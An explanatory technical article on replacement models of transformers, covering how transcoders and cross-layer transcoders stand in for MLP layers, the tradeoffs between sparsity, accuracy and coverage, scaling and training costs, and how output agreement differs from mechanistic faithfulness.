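# Faithfulness and coverage in feature-based replacement models of transformers

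## What a replacement model is

A replacement model is a version of a neural network in which units that people can interpret replace some of the original parts. The networks here are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, and researchers usually replace the MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons, explained below) so that they can follow a computation from input to output. For example, if a model completes "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" with "Austin", it is unclear from the output alone whether the model used Texas as an intermediate step or simply associates Dallas with Austin. In a joint report from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues traced prompts like this in the small open model Gemma-2 (2B). They found both units for Texas that activate units for saying "Austin" and shortcuts that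 lead straight from Dallas to Austin.

The replacement components only approximate the original ones, and their errors can change the model's answer. Researchers can cancel these errors by copying quantities from the original model. The output then matches exactly, but the copied quantities remain unexplained.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and predicts the token that comes next. It first converts every token into a vector, a list of d numbers. From there on each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and each layer of the model adds to it in two steps:

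x′ = x + Attn(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the attention and MLP layers so far. An MLP layer's output is therefore one term in a sum, and a researcher can replace that term with another vector of the same dimension.

Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer has several heads, and each head computes weights for the current token and the ones before it. These weights add up to one and are called the attention pattern. The head takes a weighted average of the contents of those positions, applies a linear transformation, and adds the result to the current token's stream. The pattern depends nonlinearly on the input, but for a given pattern the rest of the head's computation is linear.

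The MLP layer works on each position separately. In its standard form it computes

MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here W₁ maps the vector to a much longer one, σ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each entry separately (ReLU, for instance, sets negative entries to zero), and W₂ maps the result back to length d. The entries of σ's output are the activations of the layer's neurons. Each neuron corresponds to one column of W₂, and the layer's output is the sum of those columns, each multiplied by its neuron's activation, plus the constant b₂.

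The equations leave out normalisation. The model rescales the stream before passing it to an attention or MLP layer, typically by dividing it by a measure of its overall size. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

### Neurons and features

Many neurons in an MLP layer are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes the layer hard to interpret neuron by neuron. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual explanation, superposition, in which a model must represent more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept across many of them. This is possible because a space of d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular.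 If few concepts are present at any one time, the slight overlaps between their directions cause little interference.

Superposition is still a hypothesis. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which neurons became polysemantic even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own. Replacement models rest on the weaker assumption that units more readable than neurons exist and that training can find them.

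The features in a replacement model are learned units, each of which is active on few inputs and often corresponds to a concept a person can name. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly it activates, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output in proportion to that activation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, describe a feature from the first MLP layer of GPT2-small. The tokens that most directly activate it include "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so it seems to detect Eastern European, mainly Polish, surnames.

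A feature's name is a person's guess at what the feature represents and can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues first thought one feature represented sums ending in 5. When they plotted its activity over all two-digit additions, they found that it responded to adding one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9, a step earlier in the calculation.

### Describing an activation and imitating a computation

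Two kinds of network learn such features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector, expresses it as a sum of a few decoder vectors, and tries to return the same vector it received. A transcoder has the same shape but a different target. It takes the input of an MLP layer and tries to return that layer's output:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

TC(x) = Dz + c

The vector z holds the feature activations, the rows of E are the encoder vectors, and the columns of D are the decoder vectors. Training minimises ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises differences from the MLP's output, and the second penalises feature activity so that most features stay at zero on any token.

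An SAE can show that "Texas" is present in the residual stream, but not how the model computed it. It is hard to trace how an SAE feature before an MLP layer affects one after it, because the effect passes through all the layer's neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and its strength changes with the input. Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with surnames. An experiment on one input might show that a feature for Polish surnames drives some later feature, but it can't show whether English surnames would also drive it, or whether there are texts where the surname feature is active and the later one is not.

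With transcoder features the MLP's neurons drop out of the calculation. For the direct path between two features at the same token (normalisation aside), the contribution of an earlier feature i to a later feature j is

zᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where dᵢ is the decoder vector of the first and eⱼ the encoder vector of the second. Only zᵢ depends on the input. The dot product is a fixed property of the weights, and one can compute it without running the model on any text. This is the sense in which a transcoder stands in for a computation, while SAEs, as Ameisen and colleagues put it, "decompose representations rather than computations".

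Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether the harder target makes features less interpretable by blindly rating 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both for layer 15 of Pythia-410M. They judged 41 of the transcoder's features interpretable and 38 of the SAE's, which is no real difference on samples of that size. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares the two methods on a model whose true features are known in advance. The transcoder's normalised squared error was 0.01, against 0.038 for the SAE. Its decoder vectors were also closer to the true ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.709 against 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match. The comparison favours transcoders, but it also shows that a network can get the outputs almost entirely right with features that are still some way off the true ones.

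### From transcoders to circuit tracing

Researchers build a replacement model by training transcoders for all the MLP layers of a transformer, then running the transformer with the transcoders' reconstructions in place of the MLP outputs. Attention runs as before. If they add no corrections, the result is a full replacement model. A local replacement model is built for a single prompt, with corrections and copied quantities that make it match the original run.

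Replacement models draw on two lines of work from 2024. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders, which others had proposed but not explored, on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and used them to trace circuits, the small subnetworks behind particular behaviours. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used SAEs, which missed between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance in the activations. They kept the missing part as an error term with its own node in the circuit, next to the features. In March 2025 Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic combined the two ideas. They built their graphs essentially as Dunefsky and colleagues had, added error nodes, and used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the MLP outputs of later layers as well as their own. They applied the result to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a frontier model.

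### Agreement, faithfulness and coverage

Output agreement is how closely the replacement's predictions match the original's. One can measure it by how often the two models rank the same token first, by the KL divergence between their predictions (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ), or by the rise in prediction loss from using the replacement.

A replacement model is mechanistically faithful if it reaches its outputs by the same steps as the original. Two programs that multiply single-digit numbers, one by repeated addition and the other by looking up answers in a stored table, agree on every pair of digits but use different steps. Changing the running total partway through changes the first program's answer, but the second has no running total to change. Researchers test replacement models similarly, by perturbing both the replacement and the original and comparing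 the effects.

Coverage is the share of the model's computation that features account for. Researchers copy the rest from the original or leave it out. Coverage is independent of agreement. For example, a replacement that copied every MLP output would agree perfectly with the original but have no coverage of the MLP layers. Several scores measure part of coverage, but none measures all of it.

Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for several properties. Dunefsky and colleagues use it for the reconstruction error in training and for the rise in the model's loss after the swap, both of which measure how well outputs match. Marks and colleagues use it for the share of a model's performance on one task that remains when they set everything outside a circuit to its average value. Ameisen and colleagues separate the terms more carefully, discussing matching outputs under "sufficiency" and keeping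 "mechanistic faithfulness" for agreement under perturbation.

The ambiguity can lead to unsupported conclusions. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies transcoders to the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. With all 32 MLPs replaced and no error terms, the model produced qualitatively the same images as the original. The paper calls this "end-to-end faithfulness" and concludes that its transcoders are faithful enough for circuit analysis. But circuit analysis studies mechanisms, and similar images are evidence only that the outputs agree. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the general objection that if faithfulness is judged by matching outputs, any two mechanisms with the same outputs count as equally faithful. This objection is sound against the output-based use of the word, but it does not apply to the perturbation-based definition that Ameisen and colleagues give.

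### Three limiting cases

One equation covers every way of rewriting an MLP layer's output y at a single token:

y = Σ aᵢdᵢ + c + e

Unit i has activation aᵢ and output vector dᵢ, c is a constant, and e is whatever the units do not reproduce.

Suppose first that the units are simply the original neurons. Then the dᵢ are the columns of W₂ and e is zero. The match is exact on every prompt and under every perturbation, since nothing has changed, and the units account for the whole layer. What is missing is readability. Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to recover half of a small model's performance on subject-verb agreement, where fewer than 100 nodes in a feature circuit recovered most of it. (The comparison flatters the features somewhat, because the nodes included error terms, each of which is a whole vector.)

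Researchers now dispute how unreadable neurons are. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons should have used the MLP's hidden activations instead of the individual entries of its output. That change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method for ranking neurons as well, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with no reconstruction error. I don't think this ends the case for learned features, because a small set of important neurons may still lack clear meanings.

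On a question about Dallas and its state capital, the method returned 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues hand-picked 23 of them with particularly meaningful descriptions. They concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Now suppose that there are no features, and e is the entire output of the layer. The match is again exact, but the model explains nothing that happens inside the MLPs. Real graphs can come close to this. Lindsey and colleagues report that in many cases error nodes are so common that they prevent researchers from tracing the important circuits.

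The final step is to keep a sparse set of features and drop e. Every MLP contribution then runs through features, but the replacement model is less accurate. With the largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model, the replacement model's top token matched the original's on only half of their test prompts.

Accuracy and coverage conflict only because the features have to be few and readable. A transcoder is itself an MLP with one hidden layer. If the original layer uses ReLU and the transcoder is at least as wide, then setting E to W₁ and D to W₂ (and copying the constants) reproduces the layer perfectly. The sparsity penalty steers training away from that solution because it grows with every active unit. The original layer is hard to read because many units are active at once. A larger λ leaves fewer active features but increases the error. The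 penalty measures only activity, and nothing else in the training objective measures meaning, so researchers have to check separately whether people can understand the remaining features.

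## Replacing MLP layers with sparse features

### The steps inside a transcoder

A transcoder's encoder computes one pre-activation for each feature. A threshold function then sets most of these numbers to zero, and the decoder sums the decoder vectors of the remaining features, each weighted by its feature's activation.

Transcoder designs differ mostly in the threshold below which they set a feature's activation to zero. Suppose four features have pre-activations of 5, 2, 0.3 and −1. ReLU, which Dunefsky and colleagues used, removes only the −1. A weak activation like the 0.3 remains unless the L1 penalty on feature activity pushes it below zero during training. The penalty also pushes down the 5 and the 2, so the transcoder tends to underestimate the strength of features that are present.

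JumpReLU avoids this by learning a threshold θ for each feature:

JumpReLU(u) = u if u > θ, otherwise 0

If θ is 1 for all four features, the 5 and the 2 pass through unchanged and the other two become zero. TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations at each token, so with k = 1 it keeps only the 5.

With TopK, researchers directly choose L0, the average number of features active per token. (Some papers report L0 for one layer and others over all layers, so each figure below is labelled accordingly.) With JumpReLU, L0 depends on thresholds that the transcoder learns under a sparsity penalty. Penalising the number of active features directly is difficult because a small change in a threshold usually leaves that number the same, which provides no useful gradient for training. Researchers therefore use an approximate gradient that treats the jump at the threshold as a slope.

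### Features that write to several layers

In a per-layer transcoder (PLT), each layer's features reconstruct only that layer's MLP output. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), they contribute to later layers as well. Ameisen and colleagues define the CLT with two equations, written here with the layer in parentheses:

z(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) z(1) + D(2→ℓ) z(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) z(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, z(ℓ) holds the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ(ℓ) is the reconstruction of the MLP output y(ℓ). The matrix D(k→ℓ) contains the decoder vectors from layer-k features to layer ℓ. In a 36-layer model, for example, a feature at layer 3 has one encoder vector and 34 decoder vectors. A PLT has only the last term of the sum.

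Training minimises a reconstruction loss plus a sparsity penalty, both summed over layers:

Σ_ℓ ‖y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σᵢ tanh(α ‖dᵢ(ℓ)‖ zᵢ(ℓ))

The vector dᵢ(ℓ) consists of all the decoder vectors of feature i joined end to end, and λ and α are constants the researchers choose. Because tanh starts at zero and levels off at one, a strongly active feature adds about one unit to the penalty however strong it is. The penalty therefore comes close to counting active features and puts little pressure on large activations to shrink. The formula must include the length of dᵢ(ℓ) because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without changing the output, by halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector.

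The argument for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) is that consecutive MLP layers often strengthen the same information. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path of Copenhagen features in the per-layer transcoder (PLT) graph. The CLT represented the whole path with features in layer 1. This explanation is shorter, but it may misdescribe a model that actually strengthens the information layer by layer.

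For the same number of features, a CLT has as many encoder parameters as a set of PLTs but roughly L/2 times as many decoder parameters, where L is the number of layers. Ameisen and colleagues nevertheless found CLTs better than PLTs on some measures, and comparable on others, when both were trained with the same amount of compute. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two on GPT-2 with approximately equal parameter counts, using 131,072 features per layer for the PLTs and 32,768 for the CLTs. The CLTs generally scored higher on the share of the graph's influence that runs through features, but the PLTs were not dramatically worse.

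### Transcoders with a linear skip connection

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, propose a cheaper addition, a linear path from the input straight to the output:

TC(x) = D TopK(Ex + b) + Sx + c

S is a dense matrix with no sparsity penalty, added because sparse features limit how the output can respond to changes in the input. While the same features stay active, a transcoder is a linear map plus a constant, and the map's rank is at most the number of active features. With 32 active features, the output can respond along at most 32 directions. An MLP with ReLU neurons is also linear plus a constant while the same neurons stay active, but its rank is much higher because many more neurons are active at once. S can supply the part of the MLP's response to input changes that is the same for all inputs. Paulo and colleagues initialize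 S and D to zero and c to the average MLP output, so the transcoder at first returns the same vector for every input.

They tested the design on Pythia-160M, a small open model, using 32,768 features, 32 of them active per token. The plain transcoder raised the model's prediction loss by 1.23 per cent and the skip transcoder by 0.73 per cent. To check interpretability, they had a language model write an explanation of each feature and then use it to predict which texts activated the feature. The predictions were 78.7 per cent accurate for the plain transcoder and 80.9 per cent for the skip transcoder, so the skip transcoder lowered the loss without making the features harder to explain. On Gemma 2 2B, the loss rose by 0.53 per cent with a skip transcoder and 1.60 per cent with a sparse autoencoder. That comparison did not include a plain transcoder, so we can't tell from it how much of the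 gain comes from the skip connection.

Gemma Scope 2 provides evidence on more recent models. Google DeepMind (2025) released this collection of sparse autoencoders and transcoders in December 2025 for the whole Gemma 3 family, up to 27 billion parameters. It includes transcoders for every layer of all five models, with about 16,000 or 256,000 features and target L0s of 10 or 100 per layer. Each comes with and without a skip connection. The technical paper, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, reports two tests of these designs:

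- At a given L0, skip connections reduced the reconstruction error of both single-layer transcoders and CLTs. The authors present this as curves and do not put a number on the gain.
- In graphs for the prompt "The National Data Authority (N", a CLT needed fewer features than single-layer transcoders to account for a given share of the influence on the output. Skip connections reduced the number further for both. This test covers one prompt on one model, the 1B version.

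The lower error comes with lower coverage, because whatever passes through S bypasses the features. Paulo and colleagues leave the interpretation of S to future work. McDougall and colleagues defend S by arguing that MLP layers do some linear work, such as rotating a feature that is already present, and that a linear map describes this work more faithfully than a set of features would. This leaves the features to represent what is new or nonlinear.

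Lindsey and colleagues found that the lower reconstruction error from a skip connection does not reliably improve circuit tracing. On GPT-2, skip PLTs had lower reconstruction error than plain PLTs at the same sparsity, but the share of influence running through features did not rise. They suspect that the linear path also passes on errors from earlier layers. On Llama 3.2 1B, the skip connection helped on balance, but less than switching to a CLT did. Reconstruction error is therefore a poor basis for comparing skip and plain transcoders.

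### Sparsity against accuracy

The usual measure of reconstruction error is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). For one layer it is

FVU = E‖y − ŷ‖² / E‖y − ȳ‖²

where ȳ is the average MLP output and E denotes the average over tokens. An FVU of zero is a perfect reconstruction, and always guessing the average output gives an FVU of one.

More active features lower the FVU but make the explanation longer. At an L0 of 88 over all layers, a 20-token prompt produces a graph with about 1,760 active features before pruning. At an L0 of 360, it produces 7,200. Training doesn't have to reach the final level of sparsity, because researchers can later prune the features with the least influence on the output. Lindsey and colleagues found that combining sparse training with pruning works best, and they recommend training with about five to ten times as many active features as the finished graph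 should contain.

Features do not necessarily become harder to understand as L0 rises. For sparse autoencoders on Gemma 3 1B, McDougall and colleagues found that a higher L0 improved accuracy without much effect on automated interpretability scores. Features that are active on a large share of tokens scored slightly worse, and training included a separate penalty for them. The main drawback of a higher L0, at least in the range they tested, is that a person has more features to read.

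The table sets Anthropic's largest CLTs beside four that ByteDance trained on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers.

| Source | Model | Threshold | Features in total | L0 over all layers | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model | JumpReLU | 10 million | 88 | about 11.5% |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | JumpReLU | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |
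| ByteDance | Qwen3-8B-Base | Cross-Layer TopK | 1.2 million | 360 | 27.07% |
| ByteDance | Qwen3-8B-Base | Per-Layer TopK | 1.2 million | 360 | 27.64% |
| ByteDance | Qwen3-8B-Base | Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 1.2 million | 289 | 29.04% |
| ByteDance | Qwen3-8B-Base | JumpReLU | 1.2 million | 452 | 32.17% |

Anthropic's figures are normalised reconstruction errors, which usually means FVU, averaged over layers. The CLT for Haiku had three times as many features as the one for the 18-layer model and more than twice as many active per token, yet its error was nearly twice as high. The larger model appears to be harder to describe sparsely. (The training data also differed. Haiku's CLT learned from a mixture of pretraining and fine-tuning text, and the other from pretraining text alone.)

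### Dividing the active features among layers

In *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026), Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance study how to divide a fixed number of active features among layers. All four of their transcoders are CLTs, including the one with the Per-Layer TopK threshold, which is not a PLT despite the name. Each has 32,768 features per layer and was trained on 3.2 billion tokens.

Per-Layer TopK keeps the 10 strongest features in each of the 36 layers. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) averaged 27.64 per cent but varied widely between layers. It was about 5 to 12 per cent in the first few layers, over 40 per cent in layers 15 to 19, and below 4 per cent in the last layer.

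Cross-Layer TopK keeps the 360 highest-scoring features across all layers. A feature's score is its activation multiplied by the norm of its concatenated decoder vectors, so it reflects the total size of what the feature would write to the layers it reaches. Zhuo and colleagues found that, with this method, the transcoder used 12 to 14 features in most of layers 10 to 22 and fewer than one, on average, in layer 36. Some early layers also received more features than their low error would suggest, which fits a known bias of CLTs towards early features.

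The new allocation improved 27 layers and made the last nine worse, by up to 2.2 percentage points. In layers 15 to 19 it reduced the FVU by only 1.3 to 1.6 points, leaving more than 38 per cent of the variance there unexplained. The overall FVU also fell only slightly, from 27.64 to 27.07 per cent. According to the study's scaling results, described below, about 17 per cent more active features would have the same effect.

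The gap between Cross-Layer TopK and JumpReLU is much larger, at 5.1 points, even though JumpReLU had more active features. This gap reflects training problems as well as the choice of threshold. The study used a penalty proportional to (L0 − 360)², as McDougall and colleagues also do. The penalty fades as L0 approaches its target, and L0 stalled at 452. By the end of training, 41.2 per cent of JumpReLU's features were dead, compared with 3.2 per cent for Cross-Layer TopK. A dead feature is one that had not been active on any of the last 8.2 million or so tokens.

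Other groups have had better results with JumpReLU. Ameisen and colleagues found that JumpReLU with the tanh penalty did modestly better than the alternatives, and Lindsey and colleagues got their best CLTs on GPT-2 with it, although it needed more tuning than TopK. ByteDance's result is good evidence that TopK is easier to train, but weaker evidence that a well-tuned JumpReLU transcoder would be less accurate.

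Cross-Layer BatchTopK selects its active features across all the tokens in a training batch as well as across layers. This gave the lowest FVU during training, 26.98 per cent. To run the transcoder on a single prompt, without a batch, researchers have to give each feature a fixed threshold. Zhuo and colleagues estimated each threshold from batches in which the feature had been active, which made the thresholds too high, especially for rare features. With these thresholds, L0 fell to 289 and FVU rose to 29.04 per cent.

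### How error falls with size

TopK also makes it possible to vary the number of features while holding L0 fixed, and the reverse. Zhuo and colleagues trained CLTs with 8,192 to 32,768 features per layer at an average of 10 active features per layer. They then fixed the number of features at 32,768 per layer and varied the active number from 5 to 20. Writing m for features per layer and k for active features per layer, they fitted two power laws:

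FVU ∝ m^(−0.16)

FVU ∝ k^(−0.13)

Doubling the number of features lowers the FVU by about 11 per cent of its value, and doubling the number of active features lowers it by about 9 per cent.

If the fit held, halving the error with more features alone would require 2^(1/0.16), or about 76 times as many. That is 2.5 million features per layer and 90 million in total, three times as many as in Anthropic's largest CLT. Halving it with more active features alone would require 2^(1/0.13), or about 207 times as many, which is roughly 74,000 active features per token over all layers. A 20-token prompt would then have about 1.5 million active features, making the explanation useless to a human reader. If the two effects multiplied, increasing both the total number of features and the number of active features about elevenfold would halve the error.

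These calculations extrapolate a long way, because each fit covers only a fourfold range. They are also sensitive to rounding. An exponent that rounds to 0.16 could mean 67 to 88 times as many features, and one that rounds to 0.13 could mean 170 to 256 times as many active ones. Still, returns clearly diminish quickly within the measured range, and reducing the error substantially through size alone would take a very large increase.

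Zhuo and colleagues argue that Anthropic's earlier results cannot separate the effect of dictionary size from that of L0, since L0 shifts with dictionary size under JumpReLU. This is true of the Haiku runs, where error and L0 fell together. In the 18-layer model, though, Ameisen and colleagues report that error fell as the dictionary grew, while L0 stayed roughly constant.

### Training cost

Most of a CLT's parameters are in its decoder. A CLT for a model with L layers needs L(L + 1)/2 decoder matrices, whereas PLTs need L. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library and a CLT trained with it on Llama 3.2 1B. The model has 16 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions, and the CLT has 65,536 features per layer. Its decoder therefore has about 18 billion parameters, compared with around one billion in the model itself. Training on 300 million tokens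 took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. The paper reports that its CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and GPT-2 explain about 70 to 80 per cent of the variance.

CLTs for larger models take much more compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate 210 H100-hours for a CLT with 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B, using one billion training tokens. They estimate 3,844 H100-hours for one with 5 million features on the 9B model, using three billion tokens.

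Storage is another burden, since training requires the inputs and outputs of every MLP layer for every token. For the Llama run, this data took up about 20 terabytes. Draye and colleagues can compress such data up to 3.6-fold, but this adds a 12.5 per cent error to the stored values, about as large as the reconstruction error of Anthropic's best CLT.

Sparsity can save computation because only active features contribute to the output, so the decoder can look up their vectors and skip the rest. On 128 GPUs, this cut ByteDance's time per training step from 1.025 to 0.355 seconds. At that speed, a full run of 3.2 billion tokens would take about 4,900 GPU-hours instead of 14,200, excluding the GPU time needed to run Qwen to produce the training data.

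McDougall and colleagues save time by building each CLT from single-layer transcoders they have already trained. They select features from each layer, first to last, and after each selection they exclude the most similar features in later layers to avoid duplicates. The resulting CLT starts with a high L0, which further training gradually lowers to the target. Even so, Gemma Scope 2 includes CLTs only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. Zhuo and colleagues also cite compute as the reason they did not train larger CLTs, so their scaling results stop at 32,768 features per layer.

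## Running the model with every MLP replaced

A full replacement model has no corrections, so any prediction that matches the original model's must come from the features and the attention layers alone.

### The forward pass

The run begins with the same token vectors and the same first attention layer output as the original model's run. At the first MLP layer, the transcoder computes its features from the residual stream, and the model adds the transcoder's reconstruction to the stream in place of the MLP's output, after which the two runs differ.

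The next attention layer computes its attention pattern from the altered stream, so a head may attend to different tokens than in the original run. The model also recomputes its normalisation factors. The features at the next MLP layer read the result, and the process repeats up to the final logits. With a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the earlier features that write to a layer also take their activations from the replacement run.

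### Why errors compound

Suppose a per-layer transcoder (PLT) replaces an MLP in the middle of the model. The MLP receives an input x in the original run, but the transcoder receives a slightly different input x̃ in the replacement run. The difference between their outputs has two parts:

TC(x̃) − MLP(x) = [TC(x̃) − MLP(x̃)] + [MLP(x̃) − MLP(x)]

The left-hand bracket is the imitation error, the transcoder's failure to match its MLP on the input x̃. The right-hand bracket is the change in the MLP's own output when its input changes from x to x̃. Even a perfect transcoder would reproduce that change, because it results from errors at earlier layers. Attention layers also pass errors on and can copy an error from one token to others.

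The imitation error is also likely to be larger than it was in training. Ameisen and colleagues trained their CLTs only on activations from the original model, so in the replacement run the features receive inputs unlike those they learned from. Thresholds can increase the error further. If a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 1, a drop in its pre-activation from 1.05 to 0.95 takes its activation from 1.05 to zero. Reconstruction errors such as the 11.5 per cent for Anthropic's best CLT leave out these effects, because researchers measure them on the original model's activations.

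How fast errors build up depends on their directions. Seventeen errors of equal size add up to 17 times the size of one if they all point the same way, but only about four times if they are perpendicular to each other. Later layers may then amplify the total or be largely unaffected by it.

Cross-layer transcoders may limit the build-up of reconstruction error. Features at the first MLP layer read the residual stream before any reconstruction has altered it, so their activations and everything they write to later layers are the same as in the original run. With per-layer transcoders, the features that reconstruct a late layer's MLP output all read the altered stream at that layer.

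### Measuring output agreement

The simplest measure is top-token match, the share of predictions for which both models rank the same token first. It ignores all the other probabilities. KL divergence takes them into account:

KL(p‖q) = Σₜ p(t) ln(p(t) / q(t))

Here p(t) is the probability the original model gives to token t, and q(t) is the probability the replacement model gives to it. The sum is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

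Researchers can also compare how well the two models predict real text. A model's cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The rise in loss is the replacement's loss minus the original's. If the text were sampled from the original model's predictions, the average rise would equal the KL divergence. On text that people wrote, a replacement's predictions can differ from the original's and still have the same loss or a lower one.

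Loss recovered puts the rise on a scale from a damaged model to the original:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_replacement) / (L_ablated − L_original)

L_ablated is the loss when researchers remove the MLP outputs or set them to their averages. The share of loss recovered depends heavily on how much this ablation raises the loss. Suppose the original model has a loss of 3.6 and the replacement has a loss of 4.2. If the ablated model has a loss of 10, the replacement recovers 91 per cent. If a gentler ablation gives a loss of 6, the same replacement recovers 75 per cent.

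The measures can disagree even on a single prediction. The table gives made-up probabilities for the word after "For dinner we had" in a text where the next word is "pasta".

| | pasta | rice | soup | Top token | KL divergence | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.22 | pasta | – | – |
| Replacement A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | pasta | 0.77 | −0.81 |
| Replacement B | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.22 | rice | 0.001 | +0.05 |

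Replacement A has the right top token and predicts the text better than the original does, but its probabilities are far from the original's. Replacement B's probabilities are almost identical to the original's, but it fails the top-token test because "pasta" and "rice" were nearly tied. If the text had continued with "rice", A's loss would have been 2.03 higher than the original's, and B's would have been 0.05 lower.

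Of the four metrics, KL divergence is the most informative about whether a replacement behaves like its original. It uses all the probabilities and can be computed without an ablated model or the true next token. Top-token match is easier to picture, which may be why people usually quote it.

### The 50 per cent result

Ameisen and colleagues used a CLT to replace all 17 MLPs in their 18-layer model, whose first layer has no MLP. With their largest CLT, the replacement model's top token matched the original's on 50 per cent of prompts.

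The prompts were a random sample from a varied open dataset of text similar to pretraining data. To exclude "boring" tokens, the researchers kept only prompts on which the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. Because the original model is right on every remaining prompt, the match rate is also the replacement's accuracy on these prompts.

The filter probably lowers the match rate by leaving out confident predictions, which are hard to overturn, and raises it by leaving out wrong predictions, which often lead by only a narrow margin. The confidence limit alone could have a large effect. If a replacement matched 95 per cent of confident predictions and 50 per cent of the others, and the two kinds were equally common, its match rate without the limit would be 72.5 per cent. The published 50 per cent is therefore not an estimate of the match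 rate on ordinary text.

Matching half of these predictions is still far above chance, because a model chooses among thousands of tokens. Ameisen and colleagues call the evaluation "hard" because one error anywhere in the computation can severely damage the result. But they also acknowledge a significant gap. On half of these prompts, the replacement model predicts a different token from the model it is supposed to explain.

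The match rate rose with the number of features, and CLTs did better than PLTs with the same total number of features. This comparison somewhat favours CLTs because they have more decoder parameters.

Another baseline keeps the original neurons but sets every activation below some threshold to zero. A higher threshold leaves fewer neurons to interpret, and strong activations tend to be easier to interpret, but it makes the output worse. The fairest comparison is at the threshold where neurons are about as interpretable as features, which Ameisen and colleagues mark on their plot. They plot the match rates but do not state the size of the gaps. Both CLTs and PLTs did substantially better than thresholded neurons on reconstruction error, sparsity and interpretability.

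A simple calculation illustrates how modest errors could produce a 50 per cent match. If each of the 17 replacements independently kept the top token 96 per cent of the time, all 17 together would keep it with probability

0.96¹⁷ ≈ 0.50

This calculation is only an illustration, and real errors are unlikely to be independent. If the same 4 per cent of prompts failed at every layer, the overall match rate would still be 96 per cent. It could also be far lower than the calculated rate. If the top token leads by one logit and each replacement reduces its lead by 0.1, no single replacement changes the answer, but all 17 together do. Testing the layers one at a time therefore cannot establish how well the full replacement model works.

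### Replacing only some of the layers

Leaving some MLPs in place makes the model more accurate. Dunefsky and colleagues tried this on GPT2-small, which has 12 MLP layers and had a loss of 3.59 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) on their sample of web text. Replacing all 12 MLPs with transcoders raised the loss to 4.23, while replacing all but the first and last raised it to 4.06.

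A rise of 0.64 nats means that the replacement typically gives the correct next token about 53 per cent of the probability that the original gives it. Restoring the MLPs in the first and last layers removed 0.17 nats, or about 27 per cent of the rise. Those layers contain only one-sixth of the MLPs, but two configurations are too few to show whether these layers are unusually hard to replace. Restoring any two layers would also reduce the errors passed to later layers.

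An intact MLP adds no imitation error, and it responds to altered inputs exactly as it would in the original model. However, leaving MLPs intact lowers coverage. Here the features explain nothing about a sixth of the MLP layers, and any path through those layers runs through ordinary neurons.

Researchers sometimes replace just one layer's MLP. To see how a feature affects the image, *DifFRACT* changes the feature's activation and uses a transcoder only for the MLP that contains it. Every other layer runs as in the original model. This keeps errors from compounding across layers and makes the feature's effect easier to see, but it doesn't test whether the transcoders can work together, which is the purpose of a full replacement model.

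### Training for the final output

Standard training treats every layer's reconstruction as a goal in itself. It takes no account of which errors change the prediction, and the transcoders never receive the altered inputs that they get in the full replacement model. End-to-end training would address both problems. Researchers would run the full replacement model during training and minimise

KL(p‖q) + sparsity penalty

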